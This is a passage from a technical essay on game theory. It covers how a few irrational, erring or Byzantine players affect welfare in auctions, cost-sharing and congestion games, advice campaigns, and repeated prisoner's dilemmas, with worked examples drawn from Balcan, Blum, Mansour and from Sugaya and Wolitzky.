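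These results also give a guarantee that depends on the fraction β of bidders who are irrational. If those bidders are chosen at random, keeping each rational bidder in their slot from the full optimum preserves an expected 1 − β of the optimum's value. Expected welfare is therefore at least (1 − β)/2.927 of the full optimum, or about 27% when a fifth of the bidders are irrational.

### What one overbidder can do

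Suppose one advertising slot gets 100 clicks. An established advertiser values each click at $5, while a newcomer values each at 1 cent but bids $10. The newcomer wins, and the established advertiser would lose $5 per click by outbidding them. Welfare is $1 instead of $500, and the ratio of optimal to actual welfare grows without limit as the newcomer's value per click approaches zero.

This breaks the second case of the simple argument, because the newcomer bids high for a slot that creates almost no value when the newcomer wins it. The mistake may also go unnoticed, since the newcomer pays nothing if the established advertiser gives up and bids nothing. A $4 bid from the established advertiser would expose the error by making the newcomer pay $400 for clicks worth $1. But the established advertiser earns zero either way, so the auction gives them no reason to prefer that bid.

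The harm is smaller when the slots get similar numbers of clicks. Suppose there are three slots with 100, 80 and 60 clicks, and two rational advertisers who value a click at $5 and $4. Without the overbidder, they can create $820 of value in the top two slots. If the overbidder takes the top slot and pushes each of them down one slot, they create $640, or 22% less. One overbidder can occupy only one slot, so the loss depends on how quickly the clicks fall from one slot to the next.

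Both papers justify the restriction on overbidding on the grounds that bidding above one's value is never better than bidding exactly that value, and can lead to a loss. The restriction is reasonable for a cautious novice who knows what a click is worth. It does not cover a malicious bidder, or one who misjudges the value of a click, a case that Caragiannis and colleagues leave open.

The location game needs no such restriction because an erring firm cannot exclude anyone. If it opens in the wrong town, other firms can still open there, and the town's total value to firms and customers does not fall. An erring advertiser can exclude others, because a slot on a search page holds only one advertisement.

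### What a bound on total welfare leaves out

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues criticised smoothness bounds because outcomes that are bad for every player can satisfy them. In their example, N players each choose one of two identical machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. An even split is optimal, with a total cost of N²/2. If all the players choose the same machine, the total is N², twice the optimum. This is within the 5/2 bound for such games, so by that standard the outcome counts as approximately optimal.

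Yet every player has a cost of N. A player could have limited their expected cost to (N + 1)/2, whatever the others did, by tossing a coin to choose a machine. With 100 players, that is 50.5 instead of 100. The difference is larger when costs rise more steeply with load. If the cost is the square of the load, each player has a cost of 10,000 but could have limited their expected cost to about 5,000. The total is then four times the optimum, still well within the corresponding bound of about 9.6.

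A total within the bound therefore should not be treated as evidence that the players are behaving sensibly or that each is doing acceptably well. This is consistent with the theorems, which imply that equilibria and low-regret play satisfy the bound, but not that every outcome satisfying the bound is an equilibrium or has low regret. The crowded outcome is not an equilibrium, because a player who moved alone would have a cost of 1.

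Crowding also produces high regret. If everyone stays on the same machine, each player's regret is N − 1. If they all move back and forth together, staying on one machine would have given a player an average cost of (N + 1)/2, so regret is (N − 1)/2. More generally, a player with no regret does at least as well as they could have guaranteed themselves whatever the others did, because the best fixed action in hindsight is at least as good as any random mixture of actions, including the safest mixture.

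Low regret can give individuals a stronger guarantee in some location games. Suppose k souvenir sellers compete for a fixed number of tourists, M, who each buy from the first stand they meet. Blum and colleagues prove that any seller with low regret gets at least about M/(2k − 2) customers on average, however the others behave. If one seller stays away, the other k − 1 serve all M tourists, or M/(k − 1) each on average. If the absent seller then returned and set up beside one of them at random, it would expect at least half that average. A more careful version of this argument covers rivals who move every day. With 900 tourists and ten sellers, the guarantee is about 50 customers, compared with an equal share of 90.

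A second example by Piliouras and colleagues is a stronger objection to using low regret as a standard of good play. Two firms compete for two main sites, each worth 1 to a firm that has it alone and nothing to either firm if they share it. Each firm can also open a small kiosk, which adds ε (less than 1/2) whatever the rival does. Suppose neither firm ever opens a kiosk, and they occupy different main sites and swap every day. Each firm earns 1 a day. A firm that had stayed at one site with its kiosk open would have had the site alone only half the time and averaged 1/2 + ε, which is less than 1. So neither firm has any regret, although both make the obvious mistake of never opening a kiosk.

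The learning rules that lead to this outcome are contrived. Each firm follows a fixed schedule as long as its results match a stored list, and switches to a standard method if they differ. The guarantee also holds comfortably, since welfare is 2 out of a possible 2 + 2ε, which is more than two thirds of the benchmark. But an analyst who saw that both firms had low regret could not conclude that they were optimising or that the share of erring firms was zero.

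## Shared network costs when a few players behave erratically

In the location game, optimising firms were guaranteed at least half of what they could achieve alone, whatever their rivals did. No such guarantee exists when players share the cost of the resources they use. The cost of one equilibrium can exceed that of another by a factor as large as the number of players, so a few erring players could greatly increase costs by moving everyone else from a good equilibrium to a bad one.

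In fair cost sharing, each player chooses a route through a network. Every link has a fixed price, which its users split equally, and the social cost is the total price of the links in use. Suppose n players can use either of two links, priced 1 and n. If everyone takes the cheap link, each pays 1/n and nobody wants to switch. Everyone taking the expensive link is also an equilibrium, because each player pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone, but the social cost is then n times the optimum.

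The price of anarchy in these games is at most n, and Shah gives a short proof in lecture slides. A player who switched to their route in the optimum would pay at most the full price of each link on it. They pay at least 1/n of each price in the optimum, so switching would cost them at most n times as much. At an equilibrium they pay no more than switching would cost, so they pay at most n times what they pay in the optimum.

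### Why sensible moves normally do little harm

Give a link with price c and x users the value

c(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x),

and call the sum over all links the potential, Φ. A player who joins a link as its xth user adds c/x to Φ, which is exactly what they pay for it. A player who leaves removes exactly what they were paying. Every move therefore changes Φ by the change in the mover's own cost, so a move that saves the mover money also lowers Φ. Such moves cannot go on forever, and when they stop, play is at an equilibrium.

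The potential also limits the social cost C. Write H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. Then

C ≤ Φ ≤ H(n)C.

Since Φ can only fall, the social cost never exceeds H(n) times its starting value, or about 7.5 times with 1,000 players. If play starts at the optimum, the same argument shows that the price of stability is at most H(n).

Errors break this argument because they allow moves that raise Φ. *The Price of Uncertainty* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2009) studies how much the social cost can then rise. In its main model, each price a player sees may be off by a factor of up to 1 + ε in either direction. An adversary chooses the fluctuations and who moves next, and the mover responds sensibly to the prices they see. The price of uncertainty is the highest social cost that play can reach, divided by the cost at the start. In a second model, the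 prices are accurate, but the adversary controls one or more Byzantine players and can move them at any time.

### A traveller who drifts

Tiny fluctuations can do enormous damage if players accept any route that looks better than their current one. In an example by Balcan and colleagues, one traveller chooses between two links at each of a series of stages. One link always costs 1. The other costs 1 + ε at the first stage, 1 + 2ε at the second and 1 + 4ε at the third, with the extra amount doubling at each stage.

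The traveller starts on the cheap links. A fluctuation makes the cheap link at the first stage look slightly worse than the other, so the traveller switches, which adds ε to the cost. Next, the cheap link at the second stage looks worse by ε. Switching there adds 2ε, but the traveller can return to the cheap link at the first stage and save ε, for a net increase of ε. The routes follow the order of a binary counter, and each actually costs ε more than the last. With 20 stages and ε = 0.001, the cost rises from 20 to 1,069 after about a million moves.

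A traveller who always took the route that looked cheapest would never pay more than (1 + ε)² times the true minimum. The drift happens only when a player compares the current route with one alternative and ignores the rest. It can happen with a single player, and because the link prices here are also constant latencies, the same example applies to road traffic.

Best replies are much safer when many people make the same journey. Let m be the number of links, and suppose at least r people make each journey. Balcan and colleagues prove that best replies can then raise the cost by a factor of at most

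(1 + (1 + ε)²/r)ᵐ.

To see why, let c be the total price of all links used so far. The people making one journey pay at most c/r each on average, so any of them could switch to the route of someone who pays no more than that. A best reply that opens new links must look at least as cheap as that switch, so the new links cost at most (1 + ε)²c/r. Each link can be new only once, so this happens at most m times, which gives the power of m in the bound. If r is at least m, the factor is below 3.4 for fluctuations of 10%.

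### How one erratic rider empties a bus

When few people make each journey, even best replies can lead to very high costs. Balcan and colleagues show this in a set-cover game, a form of cost sharing in which each player chooses one of the resources available to them. For example, suppose ten commuters share a bus that costs 10, so each pays 1. Each could instead take a taxi reserved for them, which costs 9.

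There are also eight other passengers, numbered 2 to 9, who can join any of the ten taxis. Passenger k can also hire a car for 12/k. All eight start in taxi 1. The total price is 19, which is the optimum, and nobody can gain by moving. (With the paper's original car prices, equivalent to 10/k, one passenger could save about 1% by leaving, so the start is not quite an equilibrium.)

Now a single Byzantine rider arrives.

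1. The rider joins taxi 1. Commuter 1 can now share it for 0.90 instead of paying 1 on the bus, and does so.
2. The rider moves to passenger 9's car. Passenger 9 can share it for 0.67, instead of paying 1 in the taxi, and leaves. The rider repeats this with passengers 8, 7 and so on down to 2. Commuter 1 is left alone in a taxi that costs 9.
3. The rider moves to taxi 2. Passenger 2, now paying 6 for a car alone, can share the taxi for 4.50. (Joining commuter 1 would cost the same, and the adversary decides the tie.) Passenger 3 then saves by joining them, followed by the others in order.
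4. Taxi 2 now holds the rider and all eight passengers, as taxi 1 did just before commuter 1 joined it, so commuter 2 leaves the bus. The process repeats until the bus is empty.

At the end, ten taxis are in use and cost a total of 90. Nine of the commuters pay 9 each, but none of them wants to return to the bus, because the first to do so would pay 10. With n commuters instead of ten, the total rises from 2n − 1 to n(n − 1), so one Byzantine rider can multiply the cost by about 500 when n is 1,000.

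If the Byzantine rider left now, nothing would change. The other riders could return to the optimum at once by cooperating, so the whole gap of 71 is strategic loss. The final outcome alone would not show that an error had caused it.

This version depends on the adversary's control over the order of turns. A commuter stranded in a taxi would return to the bus if given a turn while other people were still riding it. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether set-cover games are safer when turns come in random order.

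### Doing the same with small fluctuations

One extra user can at most halve a price, so fluctuations of about 41% in either direction can have the same effect as a Byzantine rider. Smaller fluctuations can too, if there are extra players. Suppose 100 helpers share a car with one of the passengers, and each helper has their own alternative. A fluctuation of about 1% is enough to make the first helper leave. The others then pay slightly more, so another small fluctuation makes the next helper switch to a slightly more expensive alternative. When half have left, the passenger's share has doubled. Balcan and colleagues use this method to raise the cost by a factor of order ε√n/log(1/ε), for ε of at least 2/√n.

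Ehrlich (2016), in *Algorithmic, Game Theoretic and Learning Theoretic Aspects of Distributed Optimization*, gives a related construction that works for any order of moves, as long as every player keeps getting turns. In each phase, the resources players are leaving only get more expensive and those they are joining only get cheaper, so no player wants to undo a move. The increase is smaller, of order εn^(1/3)/log n when ε is at least of order n^(−1/3), but it doesn't depend on an adversary who can make players wait for their turns.

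Very small fluctuations do limited harm in set-cover games, even if players accept any apparent improvement. With m resources and n players, Balcan and colleagues limit the increase in cost to a factor of (1 + ε)²ᵐⁿ times about log n. For ten resources, 1,000 players and ε = 0.0001, this comes to about 55. For ε up to order 1/m, Ehrlich replaces the exponent with one of order m² and log n with log m. The bound then no longer depends on the number of players, so it is much tighter when many players share a few resources.

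### What protects the resilient games

Congestion games with straight-line latencies withstand fluctuations of a few percent if players make best replies in random order. The reason lies in the smoothness inequality for these games. If C* is the least possible cost, the total that players could save by switching one at a time to their part of the optimum is at least

(2/3)C − (5/3)C*.

When C reaches five times C*, the guaranteed total saving from players switching strategies individually is a third of the current cost. A randomly chosen player can then cut their cost substantially, and small fluctuations cannot mask the saving, so the potential tends to fall. For ε below 1/32, the general bound of Balcan and colleagues implies that the expected cost never exceeds 25 times its starting value. Ehrlich's version for smooth games extends the result to ε of about 5%.

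Cost sharing lacks this protection. Suppose n people can share a link priced n or a link priced 1. If they all use the link priced n, the total cost is n times the optimum, but each person pays 1 and would also pay 1 after moving alone, so nobody gains by switching. The protection also depends on random order and best replies, since the drifting traveller was playing a routing game too.

The resilient games can also tolerate Byzantine players. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound for when extra players never lower anyone else's cost and the Byzantine players never account for more than an eighth of the total cost of any outcome. The second condition limits the Byzantine players' effect on costs rather than their share of the population.

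In scheduling, resilience depends on the machines. Suppose 100 jobs each take 0.01 hours on machine A and one hour on machine B, while another 100 each take one hour on A and 0.01 hours on B. Each player's cost is the total running time of the machine they use, and the social cost is the running time of the busier machine. If every job is on its faster machine, both machines run for one hour.

A Byzantine job that takes an hour on either machine joins A, and a job there can move to B without loss. The Byzantine job then follows it to B, and a job that runs faster on B gains by moving to A. After 100 rounds, every ordinary job is on its slower machine, and each machine has 100 hours of ordinary work. Even if the Byzantine job then leaves, no job can gain by moving back alone. Balcan and colleagues show that the cost also reaches order n when turns are random.

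Fluctuations alone can raise the cost on such machines by a factor of order (1 + ε)^(n/2) for n jobs. If the machines are identical, the factor is at most 2(1 + ε), and Byzantine jobs can raise the finishing time to at most twice the optimum plus their own total running time. The long chain of harmful swaps never starts on identical machines because moving to the least busy one cannot slow a job down.

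In a consensus game, people in a network choose one of two options, and each person's cost is the number of neighbours who chose the other. The optimum is full agreement. Small errors can spread through layers of people, each slightly larger than the one before. Once one layer has switched, people in the next have almost as many neighbours on the new side as on the old, so a slight miscount makes them switch too. *The Price of Uncertainty for Social Consensus* (Bai and Sun, 2025) proves that if everyone in a network of n people miscounts by a factor of up to 1 + ε, where ε is at least of order n^(−1/4), the social cost can grow by a factor of order ε²n².

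Ehrlich finds that B Byzantine players can raise the cost of a consensus game by a factor of order n√(nB), where n is the number of players. If Byzantine players make up a share β of the population, the factor is of order n²√β. Quadrupling their share therefore roughly doubles the worst possible disagreement, and the first few erratic players do the most harm.

### Advice that only some people follow

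A few players can also move everyone from a bad equilibrium to a good one. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009) suppose that an authority runs a campaign advising each player to play their part in a good outcome. Each player independently follows the advice with probability β. These followers count as erring because they stick to the advice even when it is not a best response. The other players reach an equilibrium given the followers' actions. The campaign then ends, and everyone plays best responses until they reach an equilibrium.

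For fair cost sharing, Balcan and colleagues prove that the expected final cost is at most of order (log n)/β times the optimum. Keeping track of the constants in their argument gives a bound of H(n)/β:

1. Take a link with price c that q players use in the optimum, and let X of them follow the advice. Together, the followers pay at most c for it.
2. Each of the other q − X players could switch to their route in the optimum and would pay at most c/(X + 1) for this link. At their equilibrium they pay no more in total than such a switch would cost.
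3. The expected value of (q − X)/(X + 1) is at most 1/β − 1. Adding the followers' payments and summing over the links gives an expected cost of at most 1/β times the optimum while the campaign lasts.
4. After the campaign, the potential can only fall, so the cost rises by a factor of at most H(n).

With 1,000 players and a tenth of them following, the bound is 75 times the optimum, compared with a price of anarchy of 1,000.

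An example with two links shows where the factor 1/β comes from. Suppose one link costs 1, the other costs k, and a very large number of people are all on the second. If a fraction β follows the advice to switch to the first, the rest stay only if k/(1 − β) is at most 1/β, which means that β is at most 1/(k + 1). This threshold is a third when the equilibrium costs twice the optimum and 1% when it costs 99 times the optimum, so fewer people need to follow the advice to break a costlier equilibrium.

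Consensus games instead have a threshold at β = 1/2. Above it, if everyone has more than order log n neighbours, the authority can tell everyone to choose the same option and reach the optimum with high probability, because most of each person's neighbours follow the advice and everyone else then switches. Below 1/2, the campaign can fail completely. For example, if the population consists of two close-knit halves with opposite choices and few links between them, the people who ignore the advice still see a majority for their old choice, and the followers return to it when the campaign ends. On roads and radio bands, followers of the majority also had to make up half the population before they could hold a new equilibrium.

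The threshold result fails if people have few neighbours, because the network may consist of many small, separate groups, and for any β below 1 some of these will contain no followers. An authority that can choose whom to recruit does better. If everyone has an odd number of neighbours, recruiting half the population is enough. The authority can divide people into two groups so that each person has more neighbours in the other group than in their own, then recruit the smaller group. Most of each remaining person's neighbours are then recruits. In any network, whether or not the numbers of neighbours are odd, recruiting 23/27 of the population is enough.

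In scheduling, advice can fail unless almost every job follows it. Suppose there are as many machines as jobs, and each job is very fast on its own machine but takes an hour on any other. If just two jobs ignore the advice, they can end up on each other's machines. Neither gains by moving alone, because it would have to share its fast machine with the other's slow job. The finishing time stays at an hour, however quickly the jobs could have finished on their own machines.

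| Game | Share that must follow | Final cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cost sharing | any β above 0 | at most H(n)/β on average |
| Consensus, many neighbours | more than 1/2 | 1, with high probability |
| Matching some neighbours and differing from others, many neighbours | more than 1/2 | at most a constant, with high probability |
| Scheduling, as many different machines as jobs | all but one player | no limit if two ignore the advice |

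Covering games resemble cost sharing. Suppose a central sensor can watch 100 corridors, each of which has another sensor at its far end. Running a sensor costs its owner 0.5, and the owner of a sensor that is off pays 1 for each adjacent corridor that nobody watches. In one equilibrium, the 100 outer sensors are on and the central one is off, at a total cost of 50, although running the central sensor alone would cost 0.5. If one outer owner follows advice to switch off, the central owner gains by switching on, and the other outer owners can then switch off. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (2011) proves that, in a broad class of such games, getting near the optimum requires only a small constant share of players to follow advice.

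Without advice, players may take far too long to find a good outcome. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, consider n commuters who can each drive at a cost of 1 or split the total cost k of public transport, where k is between 1 and n. If they arrive one at a time, the first drives because taking public transport would mean paying all of k. Everyone after does the same, and the total cost is n instead of k. Random experiments would eventually lead players to the outcome with the lowest potential, but in some cost-sharing games the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

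Balcan and colleagues also study players who alternate between the advice and their own best reply, then commit to one after a trial period. In consensus games, this process works with high probability even when players have few neighbours. A player with few neighbours may have none who follow the advice in one round but several in the next, so repeated trials can succeed when a single campaign would fail.

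## Repeated cooperation in a population where some never cooperate

Players who interact repeatedly can reach a good outcome without advice from an authority, because each can make future cooperation depend on how others behave now. If everyone optimises and cares enough about the future, this can eliminate the welfare gap. But in a large anonymous population, it removes almost none of the gap once even a small share of players never cooperate.

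The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. On a scale from 0 to 1, let a player's payoffs be:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1/3, whatever the partner does, but lowers the partner's payoff by 2/3. If a fraction x of a population cooperates, the average payoff is (1 + x)/3. This average is 2/3 when everyone cooperates, which is the benchmark, and 1/3 when everyone defects.

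Suppose N players form new pairs at random each round, see only what their own partner does, and never learn who that partner is. A player with discount factor δ values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, so a patient player has a δ close to 1. Welfare means the average payoff per player per round, with later rounds discounted in this way.

Universal defection is an equilibrium for any N and δ, because nobody gains by cooperating with people who will defect whatever happens. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 for any share of permanent defectors. That share can affect only how good the best equilibrium is.

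### How patient players sustain cooperation

According to the folk theorem of repeated games, sufficiently patient players who know enough about each other's past behaviour can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that cooperation is possible even when players know only their own experience. Each player cooperates until someone defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone.

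A single defection then spreads through the population. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so in a population of 10,000 nearly everyone is defecting within about 20 rounds. The first defector gains 1/3 a round until their partners are defecting too, and loses 1/3 in every round after that, so a patient player will not defect first.

Making players carry out the threat is harder. Pei (2023, *Lecture 16*) explains that a player who meets the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the collapse of cooperation. Kandori's strategy overcomes this temptation if cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff enough, but the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

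Glenn Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), solved this problem with an amnesty. After each round all players see the same random number, which with a fixed probability signals them to ignore past defections and cooperate again. Making an amnesty more likely weakens the deterrent, but it also gives players less reason to hold back from punishing. Ellison sets the probability so that a player who thinks nobody else is defecting is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A player who has met a defection then prefers to defect, since one more defector does less damage when others are already spreading defection. If players are patient enough, they can sustain cooperation without the random number.

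An amnesty also restores cooperation after accidental defections, so patient players can still cooperate most of the time if each defects by mistake with a small probability in each round. It does not solve the problem of permanent defectors, because they defect again straight after every amnesty. Ellison acknowledged that a single "crazy" player who always defected would defeat contagious punishment.

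Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, extended the positive result far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In their proof, players communicate through their actions, for example by taking one action for a long stretch and then another. They point out that the theorem holds for a fixed population size when players are patient enough, so a very large population needs a δ very close to 1. With that much patience and no errors, the price of stability in the prisoner's dilemma is 1.

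### Why one more defector goes almost unnoticed

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that this result fails in large populations when some players, whom they call bad types, always take the same action, a*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a* is defection.

The theorem covers anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others take each action. Random pairing with unknown partners is one such game, because a player's expected payoff depends only on their own action and on how many of the others cooperate. The theorem doesn't limit what players observe afterwards. Even if everyone could see every past action, they could not single out one person for punishment.

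Take one optimising player, and let qₙ be the probability that exactly n of the others are bad. If this player started to behave like a bad type, everyone else would face n + 1 bad players instead of n. The detectability of this change is

Δ = max |Σ (qₙ − qₙ₋₁)|,

where the sum runs over a set of values of n and the maximum is over all such sets. Δ is the most that one extra bad player can change the probability of any statement about their number. The distribution of bad types is smooth if Δ tends to zero as the population grows.

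When each player is bad independently with probability β, Δ is the probability of the single most likely number of bad players among the others. It is about

1/√(2πβ(1 − β)N).

With 10,000 players and β = 0.1, the number of bad players has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30, so Δ is only 0.0133.

The key lemma is that always taking a* cannot pay much better than optimising. Let Rₙ and Bₙ be the average payoffs of an optimising player and a bad player when n players are bad. (If roles differ between optimising players, assigning the roles at random leaves welfare unchanged.)

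1. Suppose an optimising player switches to a* in every round. If n others are bad, the player gets Bₙ₊₁, because the others now face n + 1 players who behave identically.
2. At an equilibrium the switch does not pay, so Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙBₙ₊₁.
3. The right-hand side is an average of the numbers Bₙ with weights qₙ₋₁ instead of qₙ. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so changing the weights moves the average by at most Δ.
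4. Hence Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙBₙ − Δ.

There are no bad players when n = 0, so B₀ can take any value between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the strongest version of the lemma.

### From the lemma to a bound on welfare

An action a* is pairwise dominant if there is a constant c > 0 such that, in any outcome, a player who takes a* gets at least c more than a player who does not. This differs from ordinary dominance, which compares two actions open to the same player. Defection is pairwise dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, with c equal to (N + 1)/(3(N − 1)), or just over 1/3 in a large population.

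Let b be the most that total payoff can change when one player switches between a* and another action. In the prisoner's dilemma b is 1/3, because cooperating costs the player 1/3 and gives the others 2/3. If W is average welfare at any equilibrium and W_D is average welfare when everybody takes a*, then

|W − W_D| ≤ (1 − β) b ((1 + c)/c) Δ.

To prove it, let γₙ be the discounted share of rounds in which optimising players take an action other than a* when n players are bad.

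1. In each of those rounds a bad player gets at least c more than the optimising player, so Bₙ ≥ Rₙ + cγₙ whenever n is at least 1.
2. By the lemma, the average of Bₙ − Rₙ is at most Δ. The average of γₙ over the cases with at least one bad player therefore contributes at most Δ/c.
3. The case with no bad players has probability q₀, which is at most Δ. Altogether, optimising players depart from a* in at most a share Δ + Δ/c of rounds.
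4. Optimising players make up 1 − β of the population on average, and each departure changes total payoff by at most b. Multiplying gives the bound.

The discount factor δ affects only how the averages weight different rounds, so the bound is the same for every δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that earlier theorems about large populations held patience fixed while the population grew and did not rule out cooperation among sufficiently patient players.

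### The prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players

With N = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 1/3 × 4 × 0.0133, or about 0.016, so every equilibrium has welfare between 0.333 and 0.349. If all the optimising players cooperated, welfare would be 0.633, compared with the benchmark of 0.667.

The loss from errors is thus only 0.033, while the strategic loss is at least 0.284 even at the best equilibrium. Yet the bad players cause both losses, because without them sufficiently patient players could cooperate all the time and the best equilibrium would have no gap. The strategic loss is what the optimising players could still gain by cooperating unconditionally, which none of them has an incentive to do.

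The bound can be roughly halved for this game. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 a round, and pretending to be bad reduces their expected gain from others' cooperation by at most 2Δ/3. Players are therefore willing to cooperate in at most a fraction 2Δ of rounds, or 2.7% here. Welfare then exceeds 0.333 by at most (1 − β)2Δ/3, which is 0.008.

The table gives upper limits on welfare at the best equilibrium from the general theorem and from this direct calculation.

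| Players | Share β | Expected bad players | Δ | Conditional benchmark | Limit from theorem | Direct limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.633 | 0.489 | 0.412 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.633 | 0.349 | 0.341 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.666 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.666 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.667 | none | 0.579 |

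With 100 players, the theorem still allows substantial cooperation. The loss from errors is again 0.033, and the strategic loss is at least 0.144 by the theorem or 0.221 by the direct calculation. These bounds give only upper limits on welfare, and contagious punishment falls far short of them because it sustains cooperation only if all 100 players optimise, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

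The expected number of bad players, βN, matters much more than their share. A thousand bad players do about as much damage in a population of a million as in one of 10,000. The same was true of liars in the virus game.

### The jump at β = 0

When the share β is zero, patient players can reach welfare of 0.667 in a population of any size. For any fixed positive β, welfare at every equilibrium tends to 0.333 as the population grows. A bound that uses only β must therefore jump from no gap at β = 0 to a gap of 1/3 at any positive β.

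In a population of fixed size, welfare at the best equilibrium changes continuously with the probability that a player is bad. With 10,000 very patient players, contagious punishment gives welfare of 0.663 when that probability is one in a million, because 99% of the time there are no bad players. At one in 10,000, the chance that there are none is about 1/e, or 37%, and welfare falls to 0.456. At one in 1,000, welfare is barely above 0.333.

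The middle case, with one bad player on average, is also where the smoothness condition fails. Δ stays near 1/e however large the population is. The general theorem then gives no useful bound for these payoffs, but the direct calculation still gives an upper bound of 0.579.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), which contains an early version of the theorem, shows in another way how quickly cooperation breaks down. Suppose players must be willing to follow their strategies even if they learn how many others are bad. Each additional bad player must then at least halve what optimising players gain over universal defection, because otherwise an optimising player would do better by pretending to be bad. With ten bad players, less than a thousandth of the gain from full cooperation remains.

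The result also holds when some erring players follow fixed strategies other than permanent defection, such as copying their last partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, optimising players would still earn almost no more than under universal defection, as long as the number of permanent defectors had a smooth distribution.

### Firms that fail to collude

The same lemma limits collusion between firms, even though the competitive action is not pairwise dominant. Suppose N firms with no production costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output Q (or zero if Q exceeds 1). Industry profit is Q(1 − Q). A cartel would produce 1/2 in total and earn 1/4. If each firm instead best responds to the others in a single round, it produces 1/(N + 1), and total profit is close to zero when N is large.

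Patient firms could sustain the cartel if all of them optimised. Suppose a share β of firms always produces 1/(N + 1), perhaps because they do not know the others are trying to collude. At the cartel price, such a firm sells about twice its quota and earns about twice as much as the others. A firm that copied it would double its profit too, unless the others noticed and raised their output.

For large N, the argument takes one line. A naive firm earns about (1 − Q)/N, while the average firm earns at most Q(1 − Q)/N, where Q is now expected output. The lemma allows a shortfall of at most about Δ/N, so

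(1 − Q)² ≤ Δ.

As the number of firms N grows, Δ and industry profit tend to zero and Q tends to 1, however patient the firms are. The convergence is slow because the upper bound on profit shrinks only with the fourth root of N. With 10,000 firms and β = 0.1, industry profit is at most about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the cartel. With 100 firms the bound is 0.23, which barely constrains collusion.

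Whether this outcome is good depends on whose welfare counts. The firms' welfare gap grows until it equals their benchmark of 1/4. Customers' surplus, Q²/2, rises from 1/8 under the cartel to 1/2 in the limit. Total surplus rises from 3/8 to its maximum of 1/2, so the naive firms close the gap in total surplus. Firms that kept their old prices could also raise welfare, but their effect depended on their market share. Here any fixed share is enough if there are enough firms.

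### Smaller groups

Because the damage depends on the expected number of bad players, people can protect cooperation by dealing with fewer others. If players split into fixed pairs and β = 0.1, both members of a pair optimise with probability 0.81. These pairs cooperate if they are patient, the other pairs end up defecting, and average welfare is 0.603. Welfare falls short of 0.633 because optimising players stop cooperating with partners who defect, although continuing would raise the total payoff.

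Small groups usually give up some gains from trade, however. Sugaya and Wolitzky suppose that opportunities to trade increase in proportion to group size, and that everyone uses contagious punishment. The value of a group of N is then proportional to

N(1 − β)ᴺ,

which is highest when N is about 1/β. With β = 0.1, a group of 10 is worth 3.5 times as much as a single opportunity to cooperate, while a group of 100 is worth 0.003 times as much. Under their more demanding requirement that strategies remain optimal once players know the number of bad types, the best group would have about 20 members. This second figure assumes that players can reach the upper limit on payoffs, which Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture but do not prove.

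Meeting some people a little more often than others does not help. The theorem still applies to the prisoner's dilemma above as long as no pair of players is more than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as any other pair.

### Players who recognise each other

If players know who their partner is before they act, they can treat each relationship as a separate game. Each optimising player cooperates with a partner until that partner defects, and then defects only against that partner. Permanent defectors no longer disrupt cooperation between other players. With β = 0.1 and a large population, welfare is again about 0.603, far above the limit of 0.349 for anonymous players.

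This requires great patience, because in a population of 10,000 two particular players meet only about once every 10,000 rounds. The threat of losing one partner's cooperation deters defection only if δ is at least about 0.9999. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, prove that less patient players cannot do much better by passing on information through their actions. If the population size N grows faster than 1/(1 − δ), welfare tends to that of universal defection. This is because each player can convey only one bit per round, by cooperating or defecting, and conveying anything useful about N people takes a number of rounds proportional to N.

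Partners can remove this bottleneck by exchanging blacklists of known defectors before they act. News of a defection then reaches nearly everyone in a number of rounds proportional to log N. In a population of 10,000, a discount factor of roughly 0.95 would be enough to deter defection.

Simple blacklists form only an approximate equilibrium. A player who learned that nearly everyone was bad would have no reason to cooperate with the few who weren't, and the fear of reaching that point could make players stop cooperating earlier. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct an exact equilibrium with more complicated strategies. They assume that bad players talk in their own interest, so the result does not cover players who spread false accusations just to do harm. Such players would make cooperation harder to sustain.

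In some other models, bad types help cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite work by Ghosh and Ray in which players can leave a partner and look for another. The risk that the next partner will be bad makes players less tempted to cheat their current one.

### Punishments that single out defectors

Recognising defectors is useful only if others can make them worse off than the rest of the population. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, formalise this condition. An action is population dominant if anyone who takes it beats the population's average payoff by at least c times the share of players taking other actions. If bad types take such an action and their number has a smooth distribution, the same welfare bound holds, even when everyone knows everyone else's name and past behaviour.

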